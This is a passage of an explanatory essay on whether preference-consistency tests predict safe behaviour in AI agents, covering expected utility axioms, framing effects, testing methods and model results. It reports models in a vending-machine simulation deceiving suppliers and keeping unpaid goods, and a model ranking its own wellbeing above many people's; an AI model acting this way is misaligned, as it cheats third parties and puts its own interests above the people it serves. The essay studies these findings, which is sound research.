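# Do preference-consistency tests predict safe behaviour in AI agents?

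## What consistency tests measure, and what they would have to predict

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water, and its preferences should not change when the same offer is worded differently.

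A consistency test measures how closely an agent's choices meet conditions of this kind. Psychologists were running such tests on people by the 1950s, and researchers now run them on language models, which underlie chatbots and AI agents. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tested 20 models with questions that forced a choice between two options. Some people read the results as evidence about how safe or successful an AI agent will be. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the tests measure and whether the scores predict anything outside the test. In this work, "preference" means only a disposition to choose one option over another, which researchers infer from choices or answers without making any claim about feelings.

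### A cycle and a reversal

Sensible people can have preferences that run in a circle. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave an example in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). An employer cares far more about intelligence than about experience, but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. So the employer picks the candidate with the higher score if the gap is more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose Ann scores 120 and has six years' experience, Ben scores 123 and has four, and Carla scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Carla because of their experience, but prefers Carla to Ann because Carla scores six points higher. This is a preference cycle, so no candidate is the best of the three.

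Tversky then looked for the pattern in real choices. He offered students pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with worse odds. From 18 Harvard undergraduates he picked the eight whose first answers suggested cycles, and tested them once a week for five weeks. Six of the eight chose in cycles, and for five of them the pattern was statistically significant. They chose the bigger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when the gap was wide. Because Tversky selected the students, the experiment shows that an experimenter can reliably produce cycles, but not how common they are. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

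People do not always answer the same question the same way, so Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. This majority count can show a cycle even when none of the person's individual rankings contains one. For example, someone might rank three options A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the day after. Over the three days, they pick A over B twice, B over C twice and C over A twice, which the majority count treats as a cycle. The same problem could arise with language models, since researchers usually ask them the same question many times.

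The second kind of inconsistency concerns wording. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents read how many of 100 patients would survive the treatment and its aftermath, be alive after one year, and be alive after five years. The numbers were 90, 68 and 34 for surgery, and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. Others read the same facts as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Tversky and fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that 18% chose radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. Experienced physicians were as susceptible as clinic patients. Each person saw only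 one version, so the study did not observe anyone changing their choice. But if the two groups were alike, about a quarter of the respondents would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its best-known foundation in the 1940s. They worked with lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), $\{pA, (1-p)B\}$ is a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. $A \preceq B$ means that the agent finds $B$ at least as good as $A$, and $A \sim B$ means that the agent is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern required the relation $\preceq$ to satisfy four conditions.

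- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$.
- Transitivity: comparisons carry through a chain. If $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some gamble on the two extremes is exactly as good as $B$. If $A \preceq B \preceq C$, there is a probability $p$ such that $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \sim B$.
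- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. If $A \preceq B$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$ for any $C$ and any $p$.

Transitivity rules out the employer's cycle. Completeness is easier to accept for investment portfolios than for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone may have a preference gap between these, meaning that they neither prefer one to the other nor are exactly indifferent. Improving one option slightly can distinguish a gap from indifference, because an indifferent agent will then choose the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference. Many philosophers think that rationality permits gaps, provided that the agent could fill them in without breaking the other rules. Forced choices alone cannot reveal a gap, since the agent has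 to pick something, and anyone who equates preference with choice will find completeness satisfied automatically.

Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, because few people would say they would risk their lives for $10. Yet most would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing carries a tiny chance of being killed.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to independence. Given a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to an option under which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets paying $2,500 to 34 tickets paying $2,400. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, which is $2,400 under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. Independence therefore requires the same answer both times. Many people who know this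 still do not think the usual pair of answers is irrational.

### What the theorem establishes

Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite set of options from worst to best. Adding continuity and independence also gives the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff rises until the two are equally attractive. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale that has Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The numbers on this scale are utilities. The end points are arbitrary, so if Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4.

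The expected utility of a lottery $L$ that gives outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$ is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, with $L_i \preceq L_j$ exactly when $EU(L_i) \le EU(L_j)$. The function is unique once the end points of its scale are chosen.

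Two features of the theorem matter for interpreting test scores. First, it allows an observer to describe the agent as maximising expected utility, but it does not imply that the agent calculates anything or represents a utility function internally. Second, the four axioms do not limit what the outcomes are or which of them rank highest, so both benevolent and murderous agents can satisfy them.

### Rewording the same choice

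The theory assumes indifference to wording rather than stating it as one of the four axioms. The letter $A$ stands for an outcome or a lottery, not for a description of one. Ninety survivors in 100 and ten deaths in 100 are the same lottery, so they get the same letter, and the notation cannot record a preference for one description over the other. Economists call this assumption description invariance; a plainer name is consistency under reframing.

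Tversky and Kahneman stated the assumption explicitly in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), where they wrote that rational choice requires preferences not to reverse when the frame changes. In their 1986 paper, they listed invariance as a separate principle beside transitivity, and observed that it is so basic that theorists had "tacitly assumed" it instead of stating it as a testable axiom. They also counted two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of the same problem. This matters for test design because a rewording that changes what the listener can reasonably infer is a different question, so answering it differently is not inconsistent.

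A failure of invariance can lead people to choose a worse option. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most respondents (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined options, everyone chose the better one.

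An agent can pass a test for cycles in its preferences and fail a test of whether economically irrelevant features of a question sway its choices, or the reverse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the two separately, and reports that the models in its experiments rarely produced cycles. A single "coherence score" can hide the difference. Some researchers also use "coherence" to mean something else. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, where AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, it means staying on task over a long stretch of work.

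### Safe behaviour and advantageous behaviour

People may want to use a consistency score to predict either safe behaviour or advantageous behaviour. Safe behaviour means not causing serious harm, staying within what the agent is authorised to do, and accepting correction and shutdown. Advantageous behaviour gets the agent more of what it, or the person it acts for, wants.

Usefulness to the operator and safety often go together, but an agent can have one without the other. Consider an agent whose goal is to empty strangers' bank accounts. It ranks every plan by the money it expects to steal, has no cyclic preferences, and makes the same choices however the options are phrased. It would get full marks on every consistency test, and the better it chose, the more people it would rob. It is useful to its operator but unsafe. A scheduling assistant with cyclic preferences among meeting times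 is not much use, because it wastes everybody's morning, but it is safe, because it stops as soon as someone tells it to.

The vending machine simulation is a milder case with real models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol turned $500 into an average of $14,428 and won three of four games against the other two models. It also kept goods it had not paid for, and all three models deceived suppliers, which few owners of a real business would have authorised. Misconduct was not always necessary for profit, though. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), in an earlier round of competitive games Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. These simulations did not measure whether the models' preferences formed cycles,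 but they do show that anyone forecasting both profit and good conduct needs to check each separately.

### From a score to a forecast

Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes. An examiner takes a person's score on a set of puzzles as a sign of general cognitive ability, but someone has to show that the score supports that conclusion.

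Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts behaviour outside the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to AI by examining whether evaluation scores predict performance in real-world deployment. A score can be accurate and repeatable and still forecast nothing. For example, a researcher might establish beyond doubt that a model produces cycles in 1% of triples and still have no idea whether it will obey an instruction to stop.

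To find out whether consistency scores predict behaviour, one would score a range of agents and see whether the high scorers behave differently in settings the test did not cover. Then one would have to rule out other explanations. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models also have more coherent preferences. If such models also earn more money, capability could account for both, and consistency may have contributed nothing. The result might also hold only in some environments, depending on who else is acting, what feedback comes back, what is at stake and how often choices repeat. For example, skilled traders in a market may exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences that nobody would notice in an office.

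Safety is the harder outcome to check against. *Measurement Without Validity* reports an analysis of 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks, which found none on evading human oversight or self-replication. Comparing a consistency score with those benchmarks would therefore reveal very little about the failures that worry safety researchers most. A model's answers in a test may also have little to do with its actions outside it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) notes, based on earlier studies, that measured values "need not become behavioral commitments".

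### Four views of a good score

Economists have long argued that consistent agents do better, partly because a trader could run a money pump on anyone with cyclic preferences, selling them a series of swaps that ends where it began and leaves them poorer. Others treat consistency as a condition of trust. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that nobody can rely on an agent whose values are unreasonable, or whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next. Others see consistency as a warning sign, because a system that stably ranks morally loaded outcomes may have goals of its own. Some philosophers think consistency reveals little by itself, because one can fit a utility function to so many patterns of choice, both harmless and dangerous.

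## How the tests are run on language models, and how models score

All four views start from test scores, most of which come from one kind of procedure. Researchers repeatedly give a model pairs of options to choose between, turn its choices into probabilities, and check whether a single ranking could explain them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that several later studies adopt or criticise.

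### From answers to probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from small ones, such as receiving a kayak, to catastrophes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two of these at a time, as options A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They forced a choice by telling the model to reply with only the letter.

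A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times. They then asked it ten more times with the two options swapped, because many models favour a particular position or letter. Suppose a model picks the kayak nine times out of ten when it is option A and six times when it is option B. That makes 15 choices out of 20, so its probability of choosing the kayak is 0.75.

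If each pair is shown in only one order, a model that ignores the options can get a perfect consistency score. For example, if a model always answers A and the researcher always lists the outcomes alphabetically, the model will appear to prefer every outcome to all those after it in the alphabet, which is a complete ranking with no cycles. When each pair is shown in both orders, the same model picks each outcome half the time and scores 0.5 on every pair.

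Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a 0.5 of this kind shows indifference, which a model forced to choose expresses by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o had no firm favourite between two outcomes, it tended to answer A whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over both orders also gave utilities that better predicted the models' other choices. Their interpretation is plausible for close calls. But a model that answers at random also averages 0.5, and it behaves very differently from one that always answers A, because anyone who controls the order of the options can decide what the second model will choose.

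In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. This gives an exact figure without repeating the question, but it captures only a model's immediate answer, before it has written out any reasoning.

### From probabilities to utilities

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about a sample of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close and outcomes that they had rarely compared. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability that the language model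 picks $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a pet parrot has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives $\Phi(1)$, or about 0.84, so the language model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

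Researchers find the means and variances that best reproduce the observed probabilities, then use them to predict which option the language model favours in pairs left out of the fitting. The share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy. If it is high, a single set of means and variances summarises the model's choices, including those not used in the fitting.

The formula gives more than 0.5 only when $x$ has the higher mean. Because means are numbers with a fixed order, the fitted utilities never predict a preference cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and any cycle in the data lowers their accuracy. Accuracy can fall for other reasons too, so researchers count cycles separately. They pick three outcomes at random and check whether the choices among them form a cycle. The share of triples that do is the cycle rate. A model that chose between each pair at random, with equal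 probability, would have a cycle rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices are cycles.

The cycle rate also depends on the options on the list. Tversky found cycles among gambles that differed only slightly from their neighbours. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid strikes will usually differ a lot, and few people or models would rank them in a circle. A low rate on such a list does not rule out cycles among options that are nearly as good as each other.

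### Measuring the effect of wording and order

The simplest measure of consistency under reframing is the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's usual answer changes when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. It is easy to understand but crude, because it counts a drop from 55% to 45% in how often a model chooses an option, but not a much larger drop from 95% to 55%.

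Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, measured the size of the change instead. They gave 20 language models choices between gambles, and varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. Let $p(x)$ be the share of answers that choose a particular gamble in situation $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of variants of that situation, and let $X$ be the set of all situations. Their consistency score is

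$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left(\max_{x' \in S(x)} p(x') - \min_{x' \in S(x)} p(x')\right)$$

The score is one minus the gap between the highest and lowest share, averaged over situations. With a single situation, a model whose share went from 55% to 45% scores 0.9, and a model whose share went from 95% to 55% scores 0.6.

To compare gains with losses, Ge and colleagues used a different formula:

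$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\,p(\text{gain}) - \bigl(1 - p(\text{loss})\bigr)\right|$$

Here a model gets full marks for reversing its choice when gains become losses. Offered a sure $60 or a 70% chance of $100, an agent that maximises its expected payoff takes the gamble, which is worth $70 on average. If the same amounts are losses, the agent accepts the sure loss of $60, because the gamble would cost it $70 on average. The share choosing the gamble falls from 1 to 0, so the formula gives a score of 1.

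This differs from the invariance that Tversky and Kahneman described, because winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes. A cautious agent that takes the sure amount both times breaks none of the four axioms, yet it scores 0. A high score on this formula therefore partly shows that an agent chooses by expected payoff. In the lung cancer study, both groups of respondents read about the same outcomes, so consistent groups would choose radiation equally often, and the plain difference between their shares is the right measure. The shares differed by 26 percentage points, so the score would be 1 − 0.26, or 0.74.

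### Telling noise from real cycles

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time. By majority count this is a cycle. But like the person whose ranking changed from day to day, the model could have had a transitive ranking every time it answered, if it switched between three rankings in these proportions:

| Ranking | How often | A over B | B over C | A over C |
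|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 30% | yes | no | no |
| B, C, A | 30% | no | yes | no |
| All answers | 100% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

The observed percentages are also only estimates. If the 40% comes from 20 answers, the model chose A in eight of them. A fair coin comes up heads eight times or fewer in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, so the model might be indifferent between A and C.

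Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, dealt with both problems. They used two definitions of transitivity for an agent whose answers vary. Weak stochastic transitivity concerns majorities:

$$\text{if } P_{AB} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } P_{BC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ then } P_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The example breaks this rule, because $P_{AC}$ is 0.4. The mixture model asks for less commitment to one ranking. It allows an agent to draw a different ranking each time, provided that every ranking is transitive. For sets of up to five options, this is possible exactly when every three of them satisfy

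$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

This is because any ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. If A is above B in 70% of rankings and B is above C in 70%, both must hold in at least 40% of them, so A has to beat C at least 40% of the time. In the example, A beats C 40% of the time, which just meets this condition (0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1, the maximum allowed). If A had beaten C only 30% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings could have produced these percentages.

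An agent can also pass the majority rule and fail the mixture condition. If it always picks A over B and B over C, and tosses a coin between A and C, there is no majority cycle. But an agent that always had a transitive ranking in mind, and always made those first two choices, would never pick C over A.

Song and colleagues calculated Bayes factors to allow for chance. These compare how probable an agent's answers are if its choice probabilities obey the transitivity condition with how probable they are if no such condition applies. A value above 3.16 counts as substantial evidence for transitivity, and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Values in between are inconclusive, so an agent with such a value does not count as violating transitivity.

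Researchers tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, three of which came from Tversky's 1969 experiment. They wrote the odds and prizes in six formats and collected 60,000 choices. They checked these choices against two models of transitive preference, weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. Only 11 of 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. The test was hard to pass, because with five options only 12% of all possible patterns of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and 5% satisfy the mixture model.

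All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and none came from the base versions, which had only learned to continue text. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced seven of the 11. Six of the 11 came from the format that gave the odds as percentages and the prize with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the answers more variable, but they did not test this.

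### Do more capable models score higher?

Mazeika and colleagues ran their procedure on 23 language models released up to 2024. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used to measure capability. The more capable models had firmer preferences, and a fitted set of utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The cycle rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

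Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected utility formula requires. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of these are troubling. For example, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of many people.

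Firmer preferences could account for part of the fall in cycles. Suppose a researcher draws one answer per pair from a model with a stable ranking. If the model follows its ranking 60% of the time on each pair, 24% of triples will form a cycle by chance, close to the 25% expected from random answers. If it follows the ranking 95% of the time, just under 5% will. So a model can produce fewer cycles by answering more firmly, without ranking the options any differently. But a model that answered every question firmly in arbitrary directions would still form cycles in a quarter of triples, so a rate below 1% requires both a ranking and firm answers.

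Wang and colleagues found a similar trend when models had to do what they chose. In one experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer, most of them real questions from Quora. In another, they chose which of two work assignments from various occupations to begin. More capable models produced fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

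Position bias complicates this result. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and counted cycles in the models' actual choices, so a model that mostly picks whichever option comes first will produce cycles even if its preferences are consistent. When they excluded models that picked the same position about 76% of the time or more, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. On the work assignments, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

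Wang and colleagues still regard the full figures as more representative because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. The full figures are reasonable for predicting what a model will do when it is shown each pair of options once. They are less helpful for deciding whether capable models have more orderly rankings, because those models may just pick by position less often.

Ajayi and colleagues set a harder test. They changed the options and checked whether a model's answers changed as they should, rather than checking whether a fixed set of answers fits together. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first after that outcome is improved. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, so an outcome about a recession might range from a very deep one to a very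 mild one. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after checking with GPT-5.5 that the order of the steps was clear.

They then compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, using 20 forced choices for each comparison. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the ladder outcome improves. The score is the percentage of the 3,000 curves that never fall. The table gives results for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, meaning working through a question in writing before answering.

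| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and it helped the smallest, Nano, the most. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-size model without it. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, however, scored lower with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than its teacher, but they did not test this. Their results show that a more capable model is not always more coherent, at least within one family of models.

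Unlike Song and colleagues' scoring, this scoring makes no allowance for chance, so one changed answer out of 20 can create a dip and fail the whole curve. The models clearly responded to the improvements. On average, 77% of a model's curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend, and when a model compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 97% of the time.

Another weakness of the strict score is that flat curves pass. If a model chooses the ladder outcome every time, however bad Ajayi and colleagues make it, its curve never dips. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and noticeably flat curves. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a reliable upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Some of these flat curves are probably sensible, since saving a species may be better than a small sum of money at every step. But a model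 that makes many one-sided choices has an advantage on this test.

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to disagreement in the models' training text, which seems plausible, but there were only four ladders in the first category and three in the second.

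### Orderly rankings that irrelevant features disturb

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates the two kinds of consistency most clearly. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios that differed in average return and risk. All of them preferred higher return and lower risk, as a cautious investor would. Most also ranked portfolios transitively, meaning that when they chose A over B and B over C, they nearly always chose A over C. Claude 4.5 Haiku failed to do so about one time in seven.

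The researchers then offered each model two identical portfolios under different labels. A model that cares only about the content should choose each label half the time. They scored this as

$$1 - \frac{|P_A - P_B|}{P_A + P_B}$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always picks the same label. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. A model that picks one label 95% of the time scores exactly 0.1, so most of these models were choosing one label almost every time.

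They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not affect how a model chooses between the original two, but it often did. The scale again runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the odds between the original two options changed by a factor of three. These are the scores for half of the models:

| Model | Transitive rankings | Identical options treated alike | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
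|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had perfect transitivity scores, yet their choice between two identical options depended almost entirely on the label. The transitivity scores are high partly because the researchers asked each question in both orders and subtracted the effect of position before looking for cycles.

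The researchers point out that picking a label arbitrarily does no harm when the two portfolios are identical. For options that differ, they concluded that a model's ranking stays fairly stable but the strength of its preferences does not, so the instability affects choices only when two options are close. They also found that training can remove some of the instability. After they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to adopt a particular attitude to risk, its score for treating identical options alike rose from 0.836 to more than 0.98. Its score for ignoring a worse third option rose when they trained it to be almost neutral about risk, but fell to 0.800 when they trained it to be more cautious.

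All of those models answered immediately, and reasoning may do more to reduce the influence of irrelevant features than to prevent cycles. Ge and colleagues found that their 20 models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost unaffected by the order of the options or by the switch between gains and losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were strongly affected by both. The 360 Americans who faced the same choices were closer to the reasoning models in this respect.

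The reasoning models also came close to maximising expected payoff. The gain/loss formula gives high scores for that, so their high framing scores are not surprising. Their steadiness when the options swapped places is better evidence, because any agent with settled preferences should show it. Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models with different training and traced the split mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. However, they built all their tests from three basic pairs of gambles, and problems with a calculable best answer suit models that are good at arithmetic.

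Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a record of past results. Instead of a 70% chance of $100, for instance, a model would see a list of payoffs from 20 or 100 earlier rounds. Even the reasoning models' choices shifted somewhat, while the conversational models' choices changed greatly and became more like people's. Some change is reasonable, because a short run of results can misrepresent the odds.

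Mazeika and colleagues had also tested whether wording affected the results, and found little effect. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long extracts of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. This shows that the broad ranking held over a wide range of outcomes. Many choices between outcomes of similar value could still have changed, and this is where *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds the problem.

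Moral choices were less stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six blocks by how serious people had judged them to be, and presented every pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities directly from the models, so there was no sampling error.

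In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the majority choices. A model that chose at random on each of the 21 pairs would produce a complete ranking only about once in 400 attempts. The model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. A mixture of transitive rankings could account for the choices in 13 of the 60 sets. No model passed any of these tests in all 12 of its sets.

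The ranking often changed with the seriousness of the wrongdoing, though in no regular direction. Wasson and colleagues don't treat that as a fault, because someone might reasonably care more about loyalty when a betrayal is grave than when it is trivial. Changes caused by presentation order are harder to justify. Listing the same pairs the other way round changed the ranking or the cycles in it in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as the most serious wrong under one order and the second least serious under the other. A strong habit of choosing by position would produce such reversals. It could also produce a consistent ranking within each order, as with the model that always answers A, so some of the 36 successes may reflect layout more than moral priorities.

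Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages, although it had failed the test in every individual set. No averaged ranking matched any ranking that the models had produced in a single set. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders before they fit utilities, so their scores describe a model's average preference across both orders, while an agent at work usually sees its options in only one.

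## The view that consistent agents do better

If an agent's choices depend on the wording or order of the options, whoever presents them can steer it. The best-known argument that consistent agents do better is the money pump, in which a trader uses such a weakness to take an agent's money. The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first example in 1955. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as the story of a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract changes, the last of which restores the original offer.

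### Paying to end up where you started

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose the agent will pay a coin to trade any fruit for one it prefers. It has an apple and ten coins, and a trader has a pear and a quince.

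| Trade | The agent gives | The agent gets | The agent now has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | apple, 10 coins |
| 1 | apple and a coin | quince | quince, 9 coins |
| 2 | quince and a coin | pear | pear, 8 coins |
| 3 | pear and a coin | apple | apple, 7 coins |

The agent has its apple back and is three coins poorer. The trader has the pear and the quince again, plus three coins, and can repeat the trades. The agent got something it preferred in every trade, so no single trade was a mistake by its own standards.

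Gustafsson argues that anyone who really prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would give up something, however small, to get it. That could be money, time or anything else they would rather keep. This is a reply to the objection that an agent could prefer quinces to apples without being willing to give up anything to get a quince instead of an apple.

A change of wording can also lead an agent to pay to end up where it started, even with only two options. Suppose a company's purchasing agent uses a courier that delivers 95 in 100 parcels on time and charges $10 a parcel. A rival delivers 90 in 100 on time for $8. A broker charges one coin for each switch between them. When the broker quotes the parcels that arrive on time, 95 and 90 look much alike, so the agent pays a coin to move to the cheaper courier. Then the broker quotes the parcels that arrive late. Ten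 looks twice as bad as five, so the agent pays another coin to move back, which leaves it with its original contract and two fewer coins.

A test for cycles that used the same wording throughout would miss this weakness, because the agent's preference reverses only when the wording changes.

### Why capable AI might avoid these losses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. In particular, he argued that a system that could improve itself would clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function, and come to behave roughly like the rational agent of economic theory.

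The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a fuller case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He borrows an example from Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides, though nobody is trying to cheat them. Yudkowsky calls such behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another available option is never worse and is better in at least one case.

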